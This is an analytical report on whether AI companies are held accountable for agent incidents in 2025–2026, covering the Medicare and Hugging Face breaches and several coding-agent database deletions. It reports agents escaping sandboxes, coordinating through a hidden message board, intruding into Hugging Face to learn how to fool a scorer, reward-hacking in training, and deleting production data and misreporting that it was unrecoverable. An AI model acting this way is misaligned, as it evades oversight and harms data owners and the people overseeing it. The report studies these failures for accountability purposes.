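# Whether AI companies that admit fault for agent failures are held to account

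## What it would mean to accept blame without accountability

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, without a person approving each step. Businesses now rely on agents for real work, and some agents have deleted customers' data or entered other people's computer systems. The companies behind them have often apologised. Critics argue that these apologies set a precedent in which AI companies accept blame but face few consequences.

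In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system, without permission. Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not hear about it until September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). OpenAI apologised, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary inquiry. In Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, the consultant Des Viranna welcomed the company's commitments but complained that "they came after the event and only when a parliament asked for them". The complaint about timing is a little unfair, since OpenAI had published an apology and a list of changes about a week before the hearing, although Australia's prime minister had already made the breach public by then.

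The developer is the company that builds the AI model inside an agent, and the deployer is the company or person that puts the agent to work. If a shop answers its customers with an agent that runs on OpenAI's model, the shop is the deployer and OpenAI is the developer. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer.

An agent incident is an event in which an agent's actions cause harm or go beyond what anyone authorised. An agent can overstep without doing much measurable damage. For example, Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI's agents did not reach individuals' medical records. Researchers often call such behaviour misalignment, meaning that a model ignores its instructions or does something its developer neither authorised nor would have wanted. But an incident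 can also happen without misalignment, as when an agent wipes a database by faithfully carrying out a careless instruction.

### Cause, regret, fault and payment

After an incident, a company might say "our system caused this", "we regret this", "we were at fault" or "we will pay". These are different claims, and a company can make any one of them without the others, though people tend to hear them all as taking responsibility. A driver who causes a collision because well-maintained brakes failed without warning is probably sorry but isn't at fault, because fault means falling short of some standard of care. Companies also settle lawsuits while denying wrongdoing, so payment doesn't imply fault either.

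Strictly speaking, only "we were at fault" is an admission. A company that says "we will pay" may be liable, meaning it has a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, or it may be offering payment as a goodwill gesture.

The opening lines of OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) mix several of these. OpenAI stated a cause when it wrote that "our models accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to", and expressed regret when it wrote "We are sorry". In those lines it admitted fault only for the aftermath, saying it "should have handled our response better", and not for the decisions that let the agents reach the websites. OpenAI then wrote that it would "take accountability" partly by working with Australia on how developers and governments identify and disclose such incidents. This work may well be useful, but it is not the same as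 answering to the government.

### Bovens's account of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, complained that "accountability" had turned into "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrower meaning, in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

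This rules out much of what companies call accountability. A company that posts an account of a failure on its own website is being transparent, and Bovens regards transparency as very important because it gives forums information they can use. But the company chose what to include, addressed the account to nobody in particular, and doesn't have to answer follow-up questions.

Scholars disagree about whether punishment belongs in the definition of accountability. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require that sanctions be possible, even if they aren't used, because otherwise an actor is only volunteering information. A court that hears a case and decides against a fine it could have imposed has still held the defendant to account. So the fact that nobody has fined AI companies isn't enough to show that they accept blame without accountability.

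His idea of consequences is also broad, covering fines, court-ordered remedies and the embarrassment of having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. By that measure, Australia did hold OpenAI to account, at least somewhat. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that Kwon appeared before lawmakers on 6 October 2026 and conceded that the company had botched its handling of the incident. A critic can fairly answer that if bad publicity is enough, then almost every failure that reaches the newspapers counts as accountability, and the word again becomes too vague to be useful.

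Bovens was writing about European public bodies, so his analysis may not fully fit AI companies. Voters delegate power to parliaments, which delegate it to ministers, and this creates a chain of people entitled to an explanation. Nobody delegated power to OpenAI in this way. However, Bovens points out that courts and professional tribunals call people to account without having delegated anything to them, and this part of his analysis applies fairly well to companies.

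### Five tests for an agent incident

Bovens's definition is too abstract to apply to a deleted database, so the five tests below make it more concrete. The tests of notice and explanation come from his requirement that the actor inform the forum and take questions. Remedy and penalty are both consequences, but a remedy goes to the injured party and a penalty usually doesn't. The test of verified change goes beyond his definition, though he argues that being held to account should lead actors to change their behavior.

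1. Did the company promptly tell the people affected, and any authority that needed to know? This is notification, and publishing a blog post doesn't replace it. Promptness can run from the event or from its discovery. OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October 2026, all from June, and had not known about three of them until August or September, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A company can't report what it hasn't noticed, but taking two months to notice is a failing of its own.

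2. Can outsiders question the explanation? A company's own account isn't enough here. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two independent research firms published reports on the same day as OpenAI's, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, described. This is better than a company reporting alone, although the same article drew attention to what OpenAI still had not disclosed.

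3. Did the injured party receive a remedy, such as money, restored data or a court order? OpenAI's promise to fund Australian cyber defences, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), is a borderline case. It is a commitment of money, but the money is meant to stop future attacks and not to make good whatever the June breach cost.

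4. If the company breached a duty, did it face a penalty? The "if" is important. Where no law covered the conduct, the lack of a penalty reveals a gap in the law. It doesn't mean that an official let the company off.

5. Has anyone outside the company checked that the promised change happened? OpenAI says that it has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. An auditor could confirm this, and until one does, outsiders have only the company's word.

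Giving notice of a failure and explaining it are comparatively easy. The charge of accepting blame without accountability therefore best fits a company that gives notice and explains itself at length but provides no remedy, faces no penalty for a breach and checks its own fixes. Concealing an incident is a different problem, because the company hasn't accepted any blame.

### Three senses of precedent

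"Precedent" is ambiguous in this debate, but to a lawyer it means a court ruling that later courts follow. An apology can't create one, and neither can a settlement, which ends the case before a judge decides it. A ruling that a company owed nothing for its agent's actions, despite having admitted fault, would support the charge that companies accept blame without accountability. A ruling that made a developer pay would be strong evidence against that charge, because later claimants could rely on the ruling. Pending lawsuits don't count as evidence for either side.

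Accepting blame without accountability can also be an industry habit. Several companies responding to unrelated incidents with the same combination of apology, self-written report and promise would be evidence of this, especially if later companies offered less than earlier ones. Companies voluntarily compensating people or submitting to outside checks would be evidence against it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that OpenAI's competitors Anthropic and Meta have also revealed cases in which models accessed real organisations during evaluations. This shows only that several companies disclose incidents, which is a good habit. Whether they also tend to avoid accountability depends on what each company did next.

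The remaining sense concerns what regulators come to tolerate. If a regulator with the power to act accepts an apology, closes the file, and does the same thing the next time, companies will reasonably conclude that an apology is enough. Investigations closed without findings would be evidence for this, and orders, fines or new legal duties would be evidence against it.

Politicians' remarks are much weaker evidence. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, called the Medicare breach "obviously unacceptable", but after the apology he praised OpenAI for being constructive and open with his government, so his remarks could support either view. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that there is a broader regulatory retreat, citing the European Union's withdrawal of its planned AI Liability Directive and a proposal that pushes meaningful enforcement of its AI Act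 to 2027–2028. These are reasons to worry about weak rules, but they aren't evidence that regulators are forgiving companies because they apologised. Most of the large incidents also became public only after July 2026, so a regulator's silence in December may mean tolerance or just an unfinished investigation.

### When the blame lands on someone nearby

The company isn't always the one that takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that when complex automated systems fail, the blame often falls on a human operator who had little control over what happened. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

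One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and managers had earlier told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. American headlines focused on the pilots, but Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on that plane.

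In the 1980s, however, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, the blame went to the manufacturer. Elish suggests two reasons: the technicians couldn't see the malfunction, and the story reached the public only after months of inquiry. She specifies that her subject is how the public assigns blame, mostly in the United States, and not who is legally liable.

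Even when a company comes forward itself, as OpenAI did with its apologies, someone else may still become a moral crumple zone. With agents that companies sell, there is usually a person close by, either the customer who gave the agent access or the employee who approved its plan. SmarterArticles' blog post *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes interviews with 16 American workers who use AI systems in their jobs. Some had to defend decisions that the AI had made, such as refusing a loan. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," one said. The researchers chose this small sample for contrast, so the interviews don't show how common this is.

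Blame can also fall on the machine. Medsker and Virmani argue that explaining a failure as "autonomous behavior" cuts the inquiry short, because people designed the training, set the permissions and authorised the deployment. Calling an agent "rogue" can do the same. Punishing the nearest engineer isn't the answer either. Many software companies write blameless postmortems, which look for causes in systems and do not punish individuals, but protecting an engineer from punishment doesn't require excusing the company.

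### Customers and strangers

What an injured party can demand depends largely on whether it had a contract with the company. A customer has agreed to terms that may promise a refund or a way to settle disputes, but may also cap what the company owes. It can also take its business elsewhere. An injured party without a contract never agreed to a cap, but it has no contractual promises to enforce and no business to withdraw, so it has to rely on the general law, a regulator or the company's goodwill. Bovens similarly distinguishes obligations to give an account that come from a contract from those that an actor takes on voluntarily. An actor that volunteers an account can more easily decide how much to include.

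The largest incidents of 2026 affected strangers and involved agents in internal training and testing, not products on sale. OpenAI has said that the Medicare breach involved an internal-only model without the safeguards it applies to public products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the July intrusion primarily to an internal-only research prototype, which the company was evaluating without the protections it uses in production. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol is the name of the model family before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so "internal" describes the setting more accurately than it describes every model involved.

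Fault is easier to assign here in one respect, because no customer had written a careless prompt or approved a risky step, and OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so it had no other company to blame. But Services Australia and Hugging Face had not hired these agents and had no terms of service covering the tests. A customer who buys a coding agent does have a contract, but also chose the agent's permissions and may have typed the instruction that went wrong.

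## How companies explained failures of coding agents sold to customers

A coding agent writes and runs software for a user. It needs access to the user's files, and often to the keys that control a company's servers, so one bad command can destroy data within seconds. Mistakes are worst in the production database, which holds the live records a business depends on. Programmers normally test changes on a separate copy, called a development or staging environment, where errors do little harm.

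When something goes wrong, the seller can blame the customer's setup, the AI model, or another company whose service the agent was using.

### Replit and the code freeze

Replit, whose agent builds and hosts apps from a user's written instructions, did none of this in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying the product in a 12-day experiment. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he discovered on the ninth day that the agent had deleted a live database, although he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change.

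The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't reverse the deletion. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually. An article in the magazine Fast Company, quoted in the University of Alicante blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credited Replit with the recovery. The recovered database was a list of executives' contact details.

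Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". This comes close to admitting fault, because he concedes that the product fell short of a standard. NDTV reported that he also promised to refund Lemkin "for the trouble" and conduct a postmortem. A refund usually returns what the customer paid for the service, so it probably wouldn't cover the time Lemkin lost.

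Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, so that an agent working on an unfinished app couldn't touch live data. It also improved its tools for restoring earlier versions and started work on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. Separating the databases deals directly with what went wrong, and suggests that Replit blamed its own design rather than carelessness by Lemkin.

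Replit was in a good position to accept blame. It supplied the agent, the database and the hosting, so it could hardly blame another company, and it could make the repairs itself. Apologizing also carried little risk, since the incident affected one customer, who lost no data in the end.

### Amazon and the Kiro interruption

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other businesses, offers a coding agent named Kiro. In February 2026, the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* linked Kiro to an interruption at AWS in December 2025. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* cited the newspaper's sources as saying that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro make changes and the agent chose to "delete and re-create the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS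 issues blamed on AI tools* noted that the four sources were unnamed and that AWS had not published its internal report on the cause.

In a public reply, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their AWS spending, in one of 39 AWS regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. The Financial Times itself described a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 as far more severe than this one. Because there were no known losses, Amazon had little to compensate.

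Even if Amazon's explanation is right, the user who made the error worked for Amazon, so the mistake was still the company's. Blaming the user makes no difference to a customer who couldn't open Cost Explorer, but it protects the reputation of Kiro, which Amazon wants other companies to use. This is similar to Elish's moral crumple zone, although Amazon didn't name the engineer.

Amazon argued that the same misconfigured role (a set of permissions) could have caused the same trouble with any tool or by hand. It said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but this engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because an ordinary script runs the commands a programmer wrote, while an agent picks its own. Permissions that are safe for a script may therefore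 be unsafe for an agent.

Amazon also set the rules its engineer worked under. The Decoder, summarising the Financial Times, wrote that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access, which looks like a correction to its own procedures.

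Amazon's comments on a second incident were also confusing. It told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error", but its public reply called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The statements are compatible, because Amazon had also told the newspaper that the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service. But someone who read only the public reply would probably conclude that there was no second incident. Amazon says it reviews failures internally through a process called Correction of Error. This may help its engineers a lot, but outsiders can't read the reports, so they can't question them.

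### PocketOS and its suppliers

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Cursor sold the agent, Anthropic built its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, and PocketOS deployed it. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the data.

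The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave a detailed account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into mismatched login credentials. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program give commands to an online service, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also worked for deleting storage volumes. The agent used it to delete the volume that held the production database. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the backups, which were in the same volume.

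The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The newest backup he could use was three months old. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

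Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. He pointed out that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands, and that he had used a top model and given the agent explicit safety rules. He left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post. Many people online blamed Crane himself. *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"; Baba Aissa, 2026) takes its headline from one such comment.

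Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the data, and it listed the rules it had broken, which he called a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a language model asked for an explanation will generate a plausible one, which may not describe the actual cause. It also isn't an admission by Cursor or Anthropic, neither of which had made a public statement when The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* appeared. Cursor has apologised for an AI failure before, when its support bot invented a company policy. Its cofounder Michael Truell wrote "Apologies about the confusion here", according to Fortune. Cursor lost some subscribers over that mistake, but it destroyed nobody's data, so it was probably easier to apologise for.

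Crane quoted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as first replying that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab was more guarded in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that the system had simply honoured an authenticated request, as it would for any other program. But he conceded that deletions through the API, the interface for programs, took effect immediately, while people using Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds. Crane had claimed that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but accepted that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and steered people towards too much access.

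Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* read this as admitting "some culpability", which seems right. But the post's title attributes the desire to delete to "your AI", and much of the text promotes Railway's products for agents.

Railway recovered the database, and Abdelwahab wrote that PocketOS had all its data back. The Deep Dive reported that a three-month gap remained, which probably reflects the situation before the recovery. Abdelwahab's post doesn't offer payment for the lost weekend. Railway now holds API deletions for 48 hours, also delays deleting backups, and has promised to review how customers create tokens.

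Railway could have done this earlier. On 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident, a customer reported deleting the wrong volume through the same API and losing production data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The post doesn't mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as documented, and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made through the website. Railway changed the design after Crane's complaint went viral. It's unclear why Railway could recover PocketOS's data when its employee had offered the earlier customer no hope of recovery.

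### OpenAI and the "honest mistake"

OpenAI makes both the coding agent Codex and the models it runs on, so fewer companies are involved in getting the model to the customer. On 10 July 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a Codex agent deleted most of the files in investor Matt Shumer's home folder, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026). A few days later, software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that the same model had deleted his production database.

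Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, responded on 16 July in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. He wrote that the deletions mostly happened when users gave Codex full access to their computers and ran it without sandboxing (which confines a program to certain files) or automatic review of risky actions. He said the model would try to change the setting that tells programs where the user's home folder is to point to a temporary folder, then make "an honest mistake" and delete the real home folder.

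This explanation puts the user's settings first and the model's mistake second, and leaves out OpenAI's own decisions. "Honest mistake" is also an odd way to describe a product defect, since it makes the failure sound like a slip by a well-meaning employee. But Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) reports that Sottiaux went on to say this was "not how we want the system to behave", even for users who had given up the safeguards. That undermines much of the user-error defence, because a seller that says its product should be safe even in the riskiest mode can't hold the people who chose that mode wholly responsible for the loss.

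His explanation also covers only some of the damage. It fits Shumer's case, but Lemos's agent reported that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the tables in his database, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. Shumer acknowledged he had turned on full access, but OpenAI had already written in the model's system card, a document on its testing and risks, that GPT-5.6 could treat actions as permitted unless someone explicitly prohibited them.

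Shumer said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, contacted him and offered help. Sottiaux promised a detailed postmortem and more safeguards. By 20 August OpenAI had changed Codex so that it checks what it is about to delete, as Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported.

### When "user error" is a fair account

Blaming the user is fair when the user knew about a danger and could easily have avoided it. Anyone who lets an agent work on irreplaceable files should keep a copy the agent can't reach, and keeping backups was good advice long before AI. Shumer had also removed a protection OpenAI provided.

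In a Swedish case from October 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of the competition show The Challenge weeks before its release, and the editors had to start again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. If the press reports are right, somebody had given the agent access to the production server and the backup system had failed, so TV4's description is plausible. But "the human factor" could mean the person who set up the agent or the managers who relied on an untested backup to protect months of work.

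PocketOS made mistakes too. It left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read, and it had no recent backup outside Railway. A commenter in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* told others they would be fine if they didn't keep a key "in a random file like this guy did". But Crane says he had no warning of what the token could do, and Abdelwahab's account of the token process largely supports him. Fault over the backups is more mixed. Railway did document that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but most customers would expect something sold as a backup to survive the loss of the original.

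One way to separate the user's fault from the designer's is to imagine a tired person in the agent's place. If that person could cause the same disaster with one slip, the system was dangerous whoever was using it. The Railway customer of 13 April made roughly this kind of slip and lost production data without any AI. The same reasoning weakens Amazon's defence, because if an engineer with that role could have caused the interruption by hand, the role was already a problem before anyone connected Kiro to it.

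The Decoder argued that Amazon's new safeguards are hard to reconcile with its claim of user error. This is a fair challenge, but a later fix doesn't by itself prove that the earlier design was careless. Companies should improve their products after accidents, and they may hesitate if critics treat every improvement as an admission of fault. It matters more whether the company had reason to act sooner. Railway did, because a customer had just lost data in the same way. OpenAI did too, because its own system card described the tendency. The case against Amazon is a bit weaker, though it already knew enough about the risk to normally require a second approval.

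Companies' explanations of agent failures also conflict somewhat with how they sell agents. An agent saves time because nobody has to approve each step. Crane complained that Railway promoted a way to connect agents to its service the day before his database disappeared. A company that sells this convenience can still expect customers to take precautions, but it should also expect many to let the agent run unsupervised.

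### Why nobody owns the whole loss

The data loss at PocketOS had several causes. The model issued a destructive command that nobody had requested, Cursor's safeguards didn't stop it, PocketOS had left the token where the model could use it, and Railway's system deleted the volume immediately. The data would probably have survived if any one of these had been different, so each company can truthfully say that the loss depended on someone else's mistake.

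This makes it easy for a company to admit a small part of the fault. Railway could admit that its API lacked a delay, and add one, without accepting that it owed PocketOS anything for the business lost that weekend. Cursor could say that its customer had stored the token badly, and Anthropic could say that Cursor decides which commands its agent may run. All of these statements could be true without any company offering to pay for the loss.

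The rental businesses were customers of PocketOS, which was itself a customer of Cursor and Railway and got Claude through Cursor. A rental business that lost a day's trade would naturally complain to PocketOS, a small company. PocketOS would then have to recover the money from its suppliers, whose terms may limit what they owe. It would also need evidence that different suppliers probably hold, such as Railway's record of the commands and Cursor's record of the agent's instructions. Crane wrote that he had contacted legal counsel.

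Companies also avoid blame when there is no long chain of suppliers. Amazon made the agent, ran the cloud service and employed the user, yet it blamed the user. OpenAI's explanation began with its customers' settings, even though it had built both the model and the agent. The charge that companies accept blame without being held accountable doesn't fit these cases well, because the companies accepted so little blame. Replit accepted the most, and its promised refund seems to be the only public offer of money in the four coding cases.

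Someone who buys a faulty kettle can usually return it to the shop, which refunds the money and then argues with the manufacturer. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach when it made Air Canada compensate a passenger for bad advice from the airline's chatbot. But a small business that buys its agent from one company and its hosting from another has no single seller to go back to.

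## OpenAI's response after its agents broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. It has 18 million individual users and 200,000 business clients, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had both developed and deployed the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so Hugging Face, unlike PocketOS, had no chain of suppliers to deal with.

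The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and it switched off some safeguards during the test to measure the models' full abilities. This is a sensible way to measure a dangerous ability, but it makes containment more important. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, without internet access.

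### Warnings before the breach

In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI let them download from. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory this way and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission, but OpenAI didn't stop the work.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was probing OpenAI's research network. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff then advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required".

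The agents' heavy use of Artifactory knocked it offline on 4 July. The next day, another alert led responders to find that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the system down, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It also reported a flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July, the agents had built a new message board and were back on the internet.

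The decision to resume looks terrible in hindsight, though the security team had fixed the problems it knew about, and the agents got out again through a different flaw that nobody had known of. But the team treated the incident as a fault in one piece of software, when the bigger problem was that the agents kept looking for ways out. Other people at OpenAI had seen evidence of this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July alert didn't know that the message board existed, even though one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it again in June. OpenAI had most of the relevant facts by 5 July, but apparently nobody had put them together.

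Between 10 and 13 July, agents found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and used them to get into the company's systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some private data.

OpenAI didn't notice what its agents were doing. It already had software that reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works and flags bad behaviour. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but hadn't turned it on for these tests. OpenAI later estimated that an improved version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wasn't sure why any leading AI company wouldn't constantly check such records, a practice he called "101 of agent monitoring" in an interview for *The Hugging Face hack is now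 a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026).

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network started a new investigation. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July.

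OpenAI gave notice quickly once it knew of the breach, but it found out a week after the attack ended, and partly because Hugging Face had already investigated. The agents had also used accounts on four other services. On 28 July, OpenAI said it would keep notifying the owners of affected services directly. Direct notice is the right way to reach them, but outsiders can't easily check that it was given, and the technical report still refers to one of the services only as "Organization 1".

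OpenAI took longer to shut down the models than to announce the incident. On 20 July, it blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the main model's family was shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July, it found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family still active and shut that down too.

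Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) write in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that OpenAI took 64 days to end its experiments after noticing a problem, counting from the first sighting on 26 May to the last shutdown on 29 July. The dates are right, but the description is a little harsh, because OpenAI had stopped the test itself nine days before the last shutdown and described the last checkpoint as low-traffic. Still, finding that checkpoint so late suggests OpenAI didn't have a reliable list of what was running.

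Their timeline also overstates the June warning. Its entry for 27 June mentions about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages, but those figures come from an outside investigation that counted messages sent on the rebuilt board between 8 and 13 July. The June responders had enough evidence to justify stopping the test, but they weren't looking at activity on that scale.

### What OpenAI admitted, and when

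OpenAI (2026) titled its first statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The word "partner" casts OpenAI in a favourable light, given that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, although the two companies were cooperating and the statement included a friendly quote from Delangue. OpenAI accepted that its models had carried out the attack, but it didn't apologise or mention the warnings in May, June and early July.

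In the terms used earlier, OpenAI's response was a statement of cause and not an admission. OpenAI said that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and that it had deliberately left its usual safeguards off. It also encouraged other security teams to apply for access to its models. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, as saying that the statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". That seems fair, though the statement admitted little fault.

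The statement was also misleading about how the attack was detected. OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but gave no date. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but many readers would have assumed that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face by itself. Reuters then reported that OpenAI hadn't connected its agents to the attack until days after it ended. OpenAI responded that Reuters's report had "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's technical report later confirmed the delay.

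OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident", and a spokesperson repeated the adjective three days later in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). There is a good case for the word, since Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described the attack as the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and carrying out such a break-in on their own. But there had been warnings. OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet without permission and taken control of one of its internal systems. In July, they seriously damaged another company's security for the first time.

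OpenAI released more information slowly. Greg Brockman, its president, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, saying the company was still investigating. When Hugging Face published a 23-page report on 29 July, OpenAI had added only seven bullet points to its original statement (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI staff gave a much fuller account at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and the company published its technical report and a long blog post on 26 August.

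OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post it wrote that they "should have". The first wording only means that a faster response was possible, while the second concedes that OpenAI fell short. The post also states that "this incident should never have occurred" and lists weak escalation of early warnings among the causes. OpenAI thus admitted fault five weeks after the first statement.

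OpenAI also accepted some responsibility for how it had trained the main model. Its researchers found that during one training run, agents increasingly cheated by searching for hidden files and testing the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to do similar things in the cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI's admission has gaps, though. Its technical report records the decision not to stop the test on 27 June, but says it focuses on technical lessons and that OpenAI is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. That leaves an internal review to judge whether managers acted reasonably. Forlini also noticed that the report omits the exact instructions the agents received.

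### What METR and Redwood Research examined

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published a joint investigation on the same day. Three of their researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers, and OpenAI gave them the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board joined the attack on Hugging Face.

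METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) corrected OpenAI's first account of why the attack happened. OpenAI had said that the models wanted the test's solutions, but METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The agents believed that the automated scorer would also check whether they had got the answers honestly, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

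METR also supplied some of the information that Forlini had noticed was missing. It reported that the agents were instructed to use one specific flaw in the target software and warned that other approaches would fail. OpenAI had therefore not told the agents to win by any means, although some of the tasks it gave them were impossible. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken in the intended way.

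The investigation was much less useful for judging OpenAI's own conduct. The seven agreed questions covered:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents received
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- how they worked together
- whether the test itself encouraged bad behaviour

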